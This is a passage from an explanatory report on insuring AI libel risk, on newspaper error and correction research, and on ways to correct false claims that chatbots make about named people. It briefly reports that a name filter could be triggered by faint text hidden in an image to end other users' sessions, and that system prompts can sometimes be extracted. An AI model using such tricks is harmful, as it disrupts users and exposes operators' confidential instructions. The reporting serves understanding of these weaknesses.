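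Adding clients barely reduces an insurer's risk relative to its expected loss when claims are even slightly correlated. With a correlation of 0.01, going from 1,000 clients to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation only from 104% of the expected loss to 100%. If the claims were independent, it would fall from 31% to 10%.

Three standard deviations may also be far too little capital. A correlation of 0.1 could arise if clients made about 7 claims in an ordinary year, with a 1% chance each year of a serious flaw that causes about 323. The average would still be 10 claims a year, but in a year with the flaw the insurer would owe $32.3 million, nearly three times its capital and premiums combined. If it held $32 million in capital instead, the total premium would be about $4.2 million, more than four times the expected loss.

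This insurer also has a 90% chance of going ten years without a bad year. It would then see about 7 claims a year and might well conclude that it was charging too much.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers whether the failure of a widely used model meets the usual conditions for insurance. The timing is random, as insurance requires, and suppliers' incident histories give some idea of the probability. But the losses are not independent, and a premium that covered the worst case would cost more than clients would plausibly pay. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for dedicated cover of generative AI, but in the example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the premium by 79% even with the smaller amount of capital.

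Policy limits don't solve the problem either, because they cap what the insurer pays each client rather than the total it pays for a single flaw. If 300 clients each had a $1 million limit, one bad update could in principle cost the insurer $300 million.

Nobody seems to have estimated the correlation for defamation claims, and it may be lower than for other AI failures. An outage stops every client's work immediately, while a false accusation leads to a claim only if its subject hears about it and complains. Flaws can also be narrow. Kelly and colleagues found that when models failed one question, they usually answered closely related ones correctly.

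Claims can be linked through the law as well as through the model. If an American appeals court ruled that Section 230 doesn't protect generated text, every insurer's AI clients would immediately become easier to sue. Libel law for newspapers changes too, but decades of rulings give underwriters a better idea of what to expect.

### Insurers start to exclude AI

Many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover its mistakes by accident. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) was silent. Insurers have charged nothing for this risk and may not know they carry it.

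Insurers have begun to remove cover for generative AI from general liability policies, the ordinary insurance that most businesses buy. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for these risks. Insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

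Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three AI exclusion forms. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from generative AI. Another, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. In a standard general liability policy, that category includes libel and slander, so this form matters most for false accusations.

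Suppose a restaurant chain's chatbot tells a customer that a rival failed a hygiene inspection, and the rival sues. The chain's general liability insurer might have to defend it, but if the policy has the AI exclusion, the chain would probably pay for its own lawyers. The insurer could also try to invoke the exclusion if an employee had asked a model to draft a libelous advertisement and then approved it, since a court might find that the libel arose out of AI. A human check before publication could therefore reduce the risk of a lawsuit without restoring the insurance.

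AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposal would exclude any claim resulting from AI in any form. AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected such claims to increase.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so the figure doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that many businesses have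 lost cover and most have not bought a separate AI policy.

The Verisk forms change general liability policies, which publishers don't rely on for libel. A publisher has to look for AI terms in its media policy, and these terms vary by insurer. The two American media policies described earlier, from 2005 and 2007, predate today's language models. Under wording like theirs, a newspaper would probably have the same cover for a false sentence whether a reporter or a model wrote it. That cover could change at renewal, so a newspaper that publishes AI summaries should ask about it before then.

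One reason insurers give for pulling back is that many losses could occur at once. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* links the requests for exclusions to concern about "systemic, correlated losses". A news summary, *AI is too risky to insure*, reports an industry warning that insurers can absorb one large loss, which Aon put at $400 million, but not thousands at once. Aon is a broker that arranges insurance for clients, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little cover is available.

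Insurers faced a similar problem with computer attacks. The law firm Fenwick explains that older policies covered these attacks without mentioning them, until insurers excluded them and began selling separate cyber policies. Trout and colleagues say the ambiguity over coverage lasted a decade and was costly.

### Policies written for AI

A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both say they assess a model before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has its clients audited and tested against a standard it wrote. These descriptions come from the sellers, and none of the three seems to have published details of a claim it paid.

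Some of this cover pays out when a model performs worse than an agreed level. If a customer service chatbot answers 95% of test questions correctly when the policy begins and 85% six months later, the policy could compensate the company without anyone having to sue. A drop in accuracy is easier to measure than libel, but this cover offers little to people whom the model defames. Ten false accusations among a million correct answers would hardly change the score, and the payout goes to the company that runs the chatbot.

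An insurer can test a model before covering it, but the test has the same limits as other sampling. Even if 5,000 sampled outputs contain no false accusations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 600 per million outputs. The supplier may also update the model several times during a one-year policy, and the insurer would have to repeat the test each time.

The policy's wording matters as much as the testing, because an AI policy, like a media policy, has to define which claims count as one loss. Suppose a model update leads to 100 false accusations, and each results in a $100,000 claim against the same company. Its policy has a $50,000 retention and a $1 million limit per loss, with a $2 million aggregate limit. If the update counts as one cause, the insurer pays $1 million and the company pays $9 million. If each accusation counts separately, the insurer's share would be $5 million,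 but the aggregate limit caps it at $2 million and the company pays $8 million.

Trout and colleagues recommend that policies state when several claims count as one loss. They also recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. That would make cover cheaper, but it would also remove much of the protection that a company using someone else's model wants. After a false accusation, the insurer and the client would have to establish whether the supplier's model or the client's own instructions caused it, and they could do so only if the client had kept detailed logs. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Some of them sell such cover, so this goal is weak evidence of what insurers will offer.

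### How the AI companies cover themselves

Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, but a person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money for claims, perhaps in a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models.

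Anthropic was using its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. On 26 October 2026, it filed to sell its shares to the public. In the filing, the company warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such a filing, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks the incident is.

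Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no limit on the amount. If these promises cover lawsuits over outputs, Anthropic could have to cover the losses of all 1,000 customers harmed by a single flaw. That would protect the customers, but it would concentrate the losses in one company instead of spreading them among the customers' insurers.

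False accusations are a small part of what worries these companies. The $1.5 billion settlement was about the books Anthropic had acquired to train its models, so better screening of outputs would not have prevented it. Wolf River's largest estimate of its damages, $210 million, would fit within OpenAI's reported cover if the $300 million figure is right and the policy includes defamation. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, though it also made a large loss. A company of that size could absorb an ordinary libel verdict. The smaller businesses that build products on its models are in more danger, and they are the ones that general liability exclusions affect.

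### The data an underwriter lacks

A weekly newspaper can fill in most of an insurer's application from its own files, but an AI company would have to measure several of the equivalent facts for the first time.

| | Newspaper | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Circulation and revenue | Number of outputs, which can multiply within a year |
| Content | Share that is investigative, political or financial | Share of outputs that accuse a named person |
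| Checks | What triggers a legal read | Recall and false positive rate for false accusations |
| Past losses | Up to ten years of claims | A few years of claims, about models it has since replaced |
| Shared causes | Syndicated articles | Which clients use which version of which model |

The third row may be the easiest to fill. Anthropic and OpenAI already measure their filters against other dangers, and could also test them on planted false accusations. The last row is harder to fill because no client knows who else uses the same model. The supplier does, but it may regard its customer list as confidential.

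Past claims are less useful for predicting a model's risk than a newspaper's. A weekly that keeps its editor and lawyer will probably publish similar stories next year. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims involve a product that companies now use differently. According to EconoFact, insurers doubt they could cover large AI losses partly because they lack reliable incident data.

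Volume is also an unreliable guide to risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that reported AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year. That means incidents rose fourfold over two years and use rose about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80%. An insurer that based its price on revenue alone could miss both trends. But the estimate rests on public reports, so it omits false accusations that nobody noticed, and Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

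One proposal is to test the system and use its score as "quasi-actuarial data", alongside records of how much each client uses the model. Underwriters would then price the current version of the product. They would still have to guess how many errors lead to claims and how much a claim costs, with almost no evidence to go on because so few AI libel cases have been decided.

### Would insurance make screening better?

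An insurer that pays for false accusations has a reason to find out which safeguards prevent them. It can refuse to cover companies without those safeguards, or charge them more. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for this approach rather than exclusions, and CSIS complains that insurers are now "regulating by withdrawal".

The best precedent may be anaesthesia. American malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, and insurers gave anaesthetists access to confidential claims files so they could study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices got discounts of 15% to 25%. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment and drugs also improved in those decades, so insurance can't explain the whole decline. Insurers probably helped by pooling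 cases that were too rare at any one hospital to learn from.

Discounts of that size could pay for some screening. Suppose a company's chatbot writes 1 million outputs a day and a cheap classifier flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000. Searching for evidence on each flagged output at ten cents apiece would cost $36,500 a year. A 20% discount on a $300,000 premium would save $60,000, so the company would have a financial reason to add the check whether or not it cared about the people its chatbot described. An insurer could also notice the same false accusation in several clients' outputs and warn its other clients.

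However, serious flaws may be too rare for prices to reflect good practice. In the earlier example, a dangerous flaw had a 1% chance of appearing each year. A careful company that halved this chance would have the same clean record as a careless one for decades, and competition would push insurers to charge both the same low price. Trout and colleagues answer that insurers priced the risk of nuclear power accurately by the 1970s with very little data. But nuclear engineers could calculate how a reactor's parts would fail, and nobody can yet calculate how a language model's sentences will.

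Accumulation causes a second difficulty because the companies that buy policies often can't fix the model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* counts this as an advantage, since companies won't become careless about something they don't control. But higher premiums can't make them fix it either. They can add their own filter or change supplier, but they have few alternatives because three suppliers dominate the market. And if insurers keep premiums affordable by excluding suppliers' failures, those premiums no longer reflect the flaws that could harm the most people.

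Some losses are also too large for private insurers. Trout and colleagues expect them to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. A company that could not pay for such a loss has little financial reason to insure against it or prevent it, since bankruptcy would limit what it had to pay. This matters much more for biological weapons and attacks on power grids than for libel.

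For libel, the insurer's own incentives may be the bigger problem. Like a publisher that counts only its own losses, an insurer gains little from protecting people who are unlikely to sue. It also loses nothing when a filter blocks an accurate answer about a politician's conviction. An insurer that rewarded companies for low claims and ignored wrongful refusals would encourage them to make their models avoid naming people at all. It could also ask for the wrongful refusal rate, but it would have no financial reason of its own to keep that rate low.

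A self-insured AI company avoids some of these problems. It controls the model and pays the claims, so it keeps all the money it saves by preventing them. But no outsider with money at stake inspects its filters. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could insure each other through a jointly owned company, as American nuclear operators did. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the operators began inspecting one another's plants and linked the results to insurance discounts, and serious incidents declined sharply. AI developers would have a similar reason to check each other's screening, although they would first have to show their filters to their closest competitors.

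## How often do publishers correct their errors, and what do corrections achieve?

Insurance can cover the cost of a false story, but the publisher still needs to tell readers about the error. A correction is a published statement that an earlier item was wrong, with the right facts. A retraction withdraws the item or the claim. Insurers ask about correction procedures on their application forms, and most American newspapers invite readers to report mistakes. Yet a researcher found that ten of those papers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which people found factual errors.

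### How often newspapers are wrong

Researchers usually measure newspaper errors by sending articles to the people named in them and asking what is wrong. Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor in Minnesota, was the first to do this. In 1936, he mailed out 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies. Of the 591 items in his results, 46% contained an error, according to a review of the research by the journalist Jonathan Stray. Six American studies between 1965 and 1999 found rates from 41% to 60%.

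Scott Maier of the University of Oregon and Philip Meyer ran the largest audit. Their researchers clipped locally written news stories and chose from each one the first person with direct knowledge of the event. They waited until they had the whole sample before mailing questionnaires, so that reporters wouldn't learn of the study and take more care (Newswatch, *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected*, 2007).

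Accounts of this audit differ on its size and error rate. Maier's 2005 paper, *Accuracy Matters*, covers 14 newspapers and reports errors in 61% of stories. The whole audit covered 22 newspapers and found errors in just over 59% of stories, as Maier later wrote in Nieman Reports. Meyer's rates differ from Maier's even on the same data because Meyer sorted errors into different categories in his own book.

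Both totals include "subjective" errors, such as a quote out of context or a missing fact that the source thought essential. Only 48% of the stories in the 2005 paper had a factual error, such as a wrong name, a misquotation or an inaccurate headline.

Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, used nearly the same method on European regional papers.

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
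|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Stories sent out | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 3,287 (68%) | 504 (50%) | 154 (15%) |
| Stories with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Average severity, from 1 (minor) to 7 (major) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The researchers call the Italian result exploratory because so few Italians replied. The Swiss papers may not be less accurate than the American ones. Swiss sources rated the errors they found as milder, so they may have reported small mistakes that American sources let pass.

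All these figures depend on the judgement of people who appear in the stories. Those people can be wrong or resent fair coverage, and the European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) warns that the rates may be somewhat exaggerated for this reason. In an earlier study, reporters often insisted that the stories their sources complained about were accurate. But sources can also miss errors, especially about other people, and they tend to be more lenient with reporters they know.

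In an Irish study, researchers checked the facts themselves and found errors in 29 of 54 newspaper items (54%). The sample is small, but the result suggests that sources aren't inventing most of the errors they report.

The audits are less informative about libel because they survey one well-informed person per story, often an official, rather than the minor characters whom media lawyers worry about. Few of the errors would interest a lawyer, though sources considered the headline wrong in about 15% of the American stories.

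Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on a similar scale for online news. A 2017 study of digital news found spelling and grammar error rates mostly between 10% and 15%, according to NewsLab, but those rates don't measure factual accuracy.

### Four corrections from 130 requests

Maier then examined how many errors newspapers had corrected, counting only factual errors at ten dailies from the larger audit, including the Miami Herald and the Philadelphia Inquirer. According to Slate, the researchers sent 3,600 stories to sources, and about 69% of the sources replied. The sources identified 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they reviewed. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of these stories, or 1.9%. Even the best newspaper had corrected only 4.2% of its flawed stories.

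Asking for a correction hardly seemed to help. Of the sources who found errors, 130 said they had requested a correction, and the newspapers published four, or 3.1%. The other 19 corrections came from 1,090 stories whose sources hadn't complained, a rate of 1.7%. But with only four corrections, the true success rate for requests could plausibly be from 1% to 8%.

The study relied on sources' own judgments of what was wrong, so some newspapers may have had good reason to refuse a correction. Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and an editor might reasonably leave some of them uncorrected. Corrections seemed more common for front-page stories and for the worst errors, but 23 cases were too few to establish this. A false accusation of fraud may therefore have had a much better than 1.9% chance of being corrected. The data are also more than twenty years old and come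 from print newspapers.

The number of corrections a publisher prints is a poor measure of how many mistakes it makes. The New York Times averaged about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate columnist Jack Shafer attributes the rise to the newspaper's efforts to collect complaints by email and through a free phone line, not to worse reporting. When the American broadcaster NPR adopted a stricter policy in 2008, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

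### Why errors stay uncorrected

Only about one in ten sources who found an error told the newspaper. Many of the rest thought the mistake was too small to matter. Others expected a correction to achieve little or feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

This explains more of the shortfall than the newspapers' poor response to complaints does. Even if the ten dailies had granted all 130 requests, they would have corrected only 149 of the 1,220 flawed stories, or 12%.

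Publishers also lose track of complaints. In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman, Andy Alexander, discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some dating from 2004. Reporters and editors faced little consequence for ignoring a request, and their performance reviews did not usually mention corrections. The Post reduced the backlog after calling in 30 editors and other staff for retraining.

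Journalists tend to believe that the corrections system works. In surveys, most American newspaper editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error. The founder of MediaBugs, a website for reporting mistakes in the news, wrote in MediaShift (2011) that journalists are astonished when they see the error rates, and that some reply that "those aren't real errors". Someone who sees only the errors that reach the corrections column could think there are few others.

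Reporters also have a personal reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. Porlezza and colleagues compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, although everyone would gain from cooperating. A reporter who admits every mistake looks less accurate than a colleague who admits none.

A newspaper could measure its error rate without relying on complaints by checking a random sample of its own stories, and Stray suggests checking two a day. For a paper that publishes 1,000 stories a month, a month of these checks would measure an error rate near 50% to within about 12 percentage points, so a few months of checks could reveal a large improvement. The paper could then compare its estimated number of errors with the number of corrections it publishes. Stray doubts that many newsrooms will volunteer, since the first would have to tell readers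 that half its stories contain mistakes.

### A good correction policy

The person who made a mistake should not decide whether to correct it. Some newspapers give that job to an ombudsman or, at the Guardian, a readers' editor, who handles complaints independently of the editor. Somebody also has to log each correction request and follow it up, which the Post had failed to do.

Most codes require prompt correction without giving a deadline. The Society of Professional Journalists in the United States tells its members to correct mistakes promptly. The Editors' Code, which the regulator IPSO enforces for most large British newspapers, requires them to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, and to apologise where appropriate.

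A correction can help only the people who see it, so prominence matters. In Maier's study, most newspapers printed corrections in a regular place on page two or three, but the Grand Forks Herald put them deep inside the paper beside the obituaries. Online, a note at the top of an article will reach anyone who opens it later, but not someone who has already read it and never returns. The training project Trusting News published an article called *Be loud about mistakes* in response to a journalist who worried that a conspicuous correction might damage the newsroom's credibility.

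A correction should also explain what was wrong. Suppose the newspaper in the earlier bribery example had printed its first draft. It might publish this:

*A front-page article on Tuesday wrongly said that Councilwoman Dana Whitlock had taken bribes. Prosecutors have charged her with bribery, which she denies, and no court has convicted her. We published the article without checking it against the criminal complaint.*

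The notice says when the error appeared, what the facts are and how the mistake happened. Real corrections are often vaguer. In a study described in Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, only 30% of corrections said when the error had occurred, and very few explained how. A publisher's lawyer might well want to delete the last sentence of the notice, because Whitlock could use it to argue that the newspaper was negligent.

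### Silent edits

A website can replace a false sentence without telling anyone, which journalists call scrubbing. Sometimes editors remove an entire story. It is understandable for them to silently fix a misspelling or update a breaking story that changes every few minutes. But if the first version accused someone of a crime, its readers will go on believing the accusation, and anyone who copied or quoted it will have no reason to change their own text.

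Outsiders can detect some of these edits. *NewsEdits* (2022) is a large collection of article revisions that draws on NewsSniffer and DiffEngine, two tools that save successive versions of news stories. A changed sentence isn't necessarily an admission of error, though. *The MediaSpin Dataset* (2024) notes that newsrooms also rewrite headlines because of new developments or legal pressure, or to attract more readers.

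It is harder to tell how many publishers rely on silent edits. In *Corrections and the College Web*, Hettinga, Clark and Appelman searched the websites of 419 American college newspapers and found at least one correction on 237 of them (57%). Only 22 sites (5%) linked to a page with a correction policy, an archive of errors or instructions for requesting a correction. The 182 newspapers with no corrections found on their sites surely made mistakes too, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had removed them silently, corrected them in print or left them online. Nine newspapers had announced a correction without saying what had been wrong, which is little better for the reader than a silent edit.

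### What a correction is worth in court

Many American states reward publishers that correct a libel. California's law (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 48a*) gives the injured person 20 days after learning of the story to send a written demand that identifies the false statements. The publisher then has three weeks to print a correction roughly as conspicuous as the original, so a silent edit would probably not qualify.

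If the publisher complies, the plaintiff can recover only "special damages", meaning provable financial losses. The same limit applies to a plaintiff who never sends a demand. If the publisher doesn't comply, the plaintiff can also claim general damages for lost reputation and hurt feelings, and punitive damages, but only if the publisher acted out of hatred or ill will. The statute calls this "actual malice", a term that means something different in constitutional libel law.

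Suppose a newspaper falsely reports rats in a café. The owner can prove $40,000 in lost bookings and wants another $400,000 for the damage to her reputation. A proper correction limits her claim to $40,000. A retired teacher wrongly called a thief might have no financial losses, and would then get only a correction.

The law also covers television, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1709. Retraction*. The California Legislature's *AB 998* (2015) extended it to weekly and online news publications, on the ground that they too publish breaking news without time to check everything. The Legislature did not intend it to cover casual posts on social networks and forums.

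England encourages corrections through the "offer of amends", a procedure in the *Defamation Act 1996*. The publisher offers in writing to publish a suitable correction and a sufficient apology, and to pay compensation and legal costs. It must make the offer before filing a defence. If the claimant accepts, the lawsuit ends. A judge sets the compensation if the two sides can't agree on it.

A claimant who refuses the offer will usually lose, because the offer is then a complete defence unless the claimant proves that the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement referred to the claimant and was both false and defamatory. A publisher that relies on this defence can't use any other, such as truth. Scotland replaced these sections with its own law in 2022.

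Judges reduce compensation to reward publishers for making an offer of amends. The actor Jimmy Nail accepted such an offer from HarperCollins and another defendant but turned down £37,500 in compensation. The judge halved the award he would otherwise have made because he thought defendants would have little reason to use the procedure without such a discount, as Litigation Letter's *Offer of amends* reports. In a case against the publisher of the Daily Mirror, the Court of Appeal started from £100,000 and kept the trial judge's 50% discount, according to Litigation Letter's *Defamation apology and offer of amends*.

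Making the offer isn't enough to earn the full discount. In *Barron v Collins* (2017), the defendant did nothing to repair the harm after the claimants accepted, and the judge reduced the damages by only 10% (New Law Journal, *Libel & slander*, 2017). Each claimant received £54,000, which implies a starting point of £60,000. A 50% discount would have reduced each award to £30,000.

A quick apology may defeat a claim. Claimants in England must show serious harm to their reputation. In *Cooke v MGN*, a Sunday newspaper apologised in its next edition, and by the first hearing the apology was easier to find online than the article. According to Carter-Ruck's *Sorry seems to be the hardest word*, the court thought this was enough to remove or at least minimise any bad impression of the claimants.

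### What corrections do to readers

In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) tested how a retraction affects readers. They showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Toronto man had become an executioner for ISIS. The story resembled real reports that the CBC and the New York Times had retracted because their source was unreliable.

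Participants then saw a second feed that contained the CBC's retraction, a critic's tweet questioning the story, both or neither, depending on their group. Afterwards they rated the claim's accuracy and their trust in the CBC, each on a four-point scale. The table compares the other groups with the one that saw neither message.

| Message | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
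| Critic's tweet | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, critic first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction reduced the share of people who thought the claim accurate from 63% to 19%. It had a large effect on belief (0.91 standard deviations) and a small one on trust (0.12). Still, a publisher that cared only about its reputation would do better to say nothing. Retracting the story lowered trust further even after a critic had pointed out the error, and admitting the error before the critic did not measurably protect trust.

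The experiment used one story from the CBC, a broadcaster that few Americans know well, and measured trust within minutes. The critic only asked questions, while the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short. A critic with proof might have done more damage to a publisher that stayed silent. The CBC also withdrew its story's central claim, which is far more serious than correcting a job title. In an earlier Swedish experiment, correcting the price of a water park made no difference to readers' trust.

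Dan Gillmor, one of the researchers, argues in a Nieman Lab article that journalists should care most about informing their audience correctly, and should accept a short-term loss of credibility to do so (Gillmor, 2023). The loss may be partly deserved, because someone who learns that the CBC relied on an unreliable source has a reason to trust it slightly less. In Maier's audit, sources who found more errors in a story rated the newspaper as less credible, whether or not it had corrected anything.

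Publishers may be able to limit the loss of trust by explaining why corrections are valuable. In *Explain Yourself*, de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026) randomly assigned 178 people to read science news with or without a correction, and with or without such an explanation. Corrections made the author seem less expert, but the explanations raised trust in the author and the article. Each group had only about 45 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Corrections also don't always reduce trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own error kept its credibility.

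In these experiments, the researchers showed everyone the correction, but a newspaper can't make all of a story's readers see one. If only 10% of them saw a retraction as effective as the CBC's, the share who believed the claim would fall from 63% to about 59%. This suggests that making corrections more prominent would help more than improving their wording.

Readers who accept a correction may still think worse of the person it concerns. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed Americans social media posts about fictional politicians. Some politicians were accused of misconduct in one post and cleared with facts in a second, and others were never accused. In two experiments with 437 and 517 participants, people rated the wrongly accused politicians about half a standard deviation lower than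 those never accused. The gap was about half as large after 20 to 30 minutes and had not shrunk further two days later.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this, since the gap remained even when participants correctly remembered both posts. Two earlier sets of studies found that a retraction could fully repair someone's image, but they used short stories about people who weren't politicians. Voters may be quicker to suspect a candidate, or more cautious about choosing one, than readers judging a stranger.

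If the effect also holds for real people, California's law has a serious weakness. A publisher that prints a proper correction no longer has to pay for the plaintiff's lost reputation, even though readers may still think less of someone they know is innocent. The English procedure provides compensation as well as a correction, which is better for the injured person.

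## What would it take to correct a model?

A newspaper can amend a published article, but a model writes a new text for each user, so there is no single text to amend. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record who had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb (2025), the output said that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It also correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

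The error may lie in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine which words are likely to come next. The weights can produce the error without containing any sentence about Holmen and murder. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is new text, not a copy of something false in the training data. If the model searches the web before answering, the error may come from a page it found. Chance also matters, since the same question can produce a false claim of a murder conviction on one try and a harmless answer on the next.

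It is therefore hard to tell whether a correction has worked. A fix may stop the model from producing the sentence that Holmen saw but not from making the same accusation in other words, and the next version of the model may repeat the accusation.

### Blocking a name

The crudest remedy is a filter that stops the output whenever a forbidden name appears. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT also stopped at David Mayer's name until OpenAI lifted that block.

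Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed corporate misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the statements, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter them out.

Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, asked OpenAI about the filter and described its answer in an essay reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the internet research centre he co-founded. OpenAI said it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making things up about those people. It had built the filter in early 2023 and hardly changed it since. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI had spot-checked the names of a few professors and found that the model made up claims about him.

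The filter missed Zittrain's name if it included his middle initial. It also didn't cover OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models, so a chatbot built on the same model could have continued to generate false accusations against Hood. And it blocked true statements along with false ones, so users couldn't learn from ChatGPT that Hood was a whistleblower.

The filter also affected people who had nothing to do with the complaint. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. While that block lasted, a teacher with a pupil named David Mayer couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that someone could end another person's session by hiding the name in faint lettering in an image. If a company blocked 10,000 names and each belonged to 100 other people, the filter would affect a million people who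 had never complained. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls this kind of blocking a cheap way to avoid nuisance legal threats and argues that it can't last.

### Correcting the source or adding an instruction

If a false claim comes from a web page, the publisher can correct the page, and the model's answers should improve once its search tool reads the new version. The correction also helps every other chatbot and search engine that uses the page. But it doesn't help a company like Wolf River, the solar company that says none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation.

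Web search can also reduce errors that come from the weights, because the model can draw on real pages. OpenAI had added search to ChatGPT by the time of the Norwegian complaint, and noyb acknowledged that this might make the murder story less likely to return. But many of the pages that now mention Holmen are probably about that story, and a careless summary of them could repeat it as fact.

A company can also add a correction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, such as that Brian Hood was a whistleblower and did not go to prison for bribery. The correction could take effect almost at once and, unlike a name block, lets the model give the right answer. But 10,000 corrections of 30 words each would add 300,000 words to every request. A program could avoid this by adding a correction only when the person's name comes up. The model might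 still fail to follow the correction, and users can sometimes extract a system prompt, which could reveal who had complained and about what.

### Further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of better answers. noyb wants the regulator to order it in Holmen's case. The examples might pair many questions about him with the answer that the model has no reliable information. This training can also correct answers to questions that aren't in the examples, but the company has to prepare the examples, train the model and test it again, which takes much longer than adding a filter. The model could also start giving the same answer about people it has good information about.

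Another option is to change the next model's training data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, or DPC (2026), describes a settled complaint in which a company said it would filter a person's verified personal data out of future training runs. Filtering doesn't change models already in use, and it wouldn't remove an invented claim that was never in the data. A model that had seen fewer true facts about Holmen might also invent more about him.

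### Editing what the model has stored

Researchers have also tried to change single facts directly in the weights. They treat part of the model as a look-up table, in which a matrix *W* turns a key *k*, representing the subject, into a value that steers the model towards an answer. To make the key *k*₁ produce a new value *v*₁, the simplest method adds this to *W*:

Δ = (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) *k*₁ᵀ / (*k*₁ᵀ*k*₁).

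The edited matrix then gives exactly *v*₁ for *k*₁. But the output for any other key *k* also shifts, by (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) times (*k*₁ᵀ*k*)/(*k*₁ᵀ*k*₁). If that fraction is 0.2, an unrelated fact receives a fifth of the change intended for the first. Over thousands of edits, these unwanted shifts add up.

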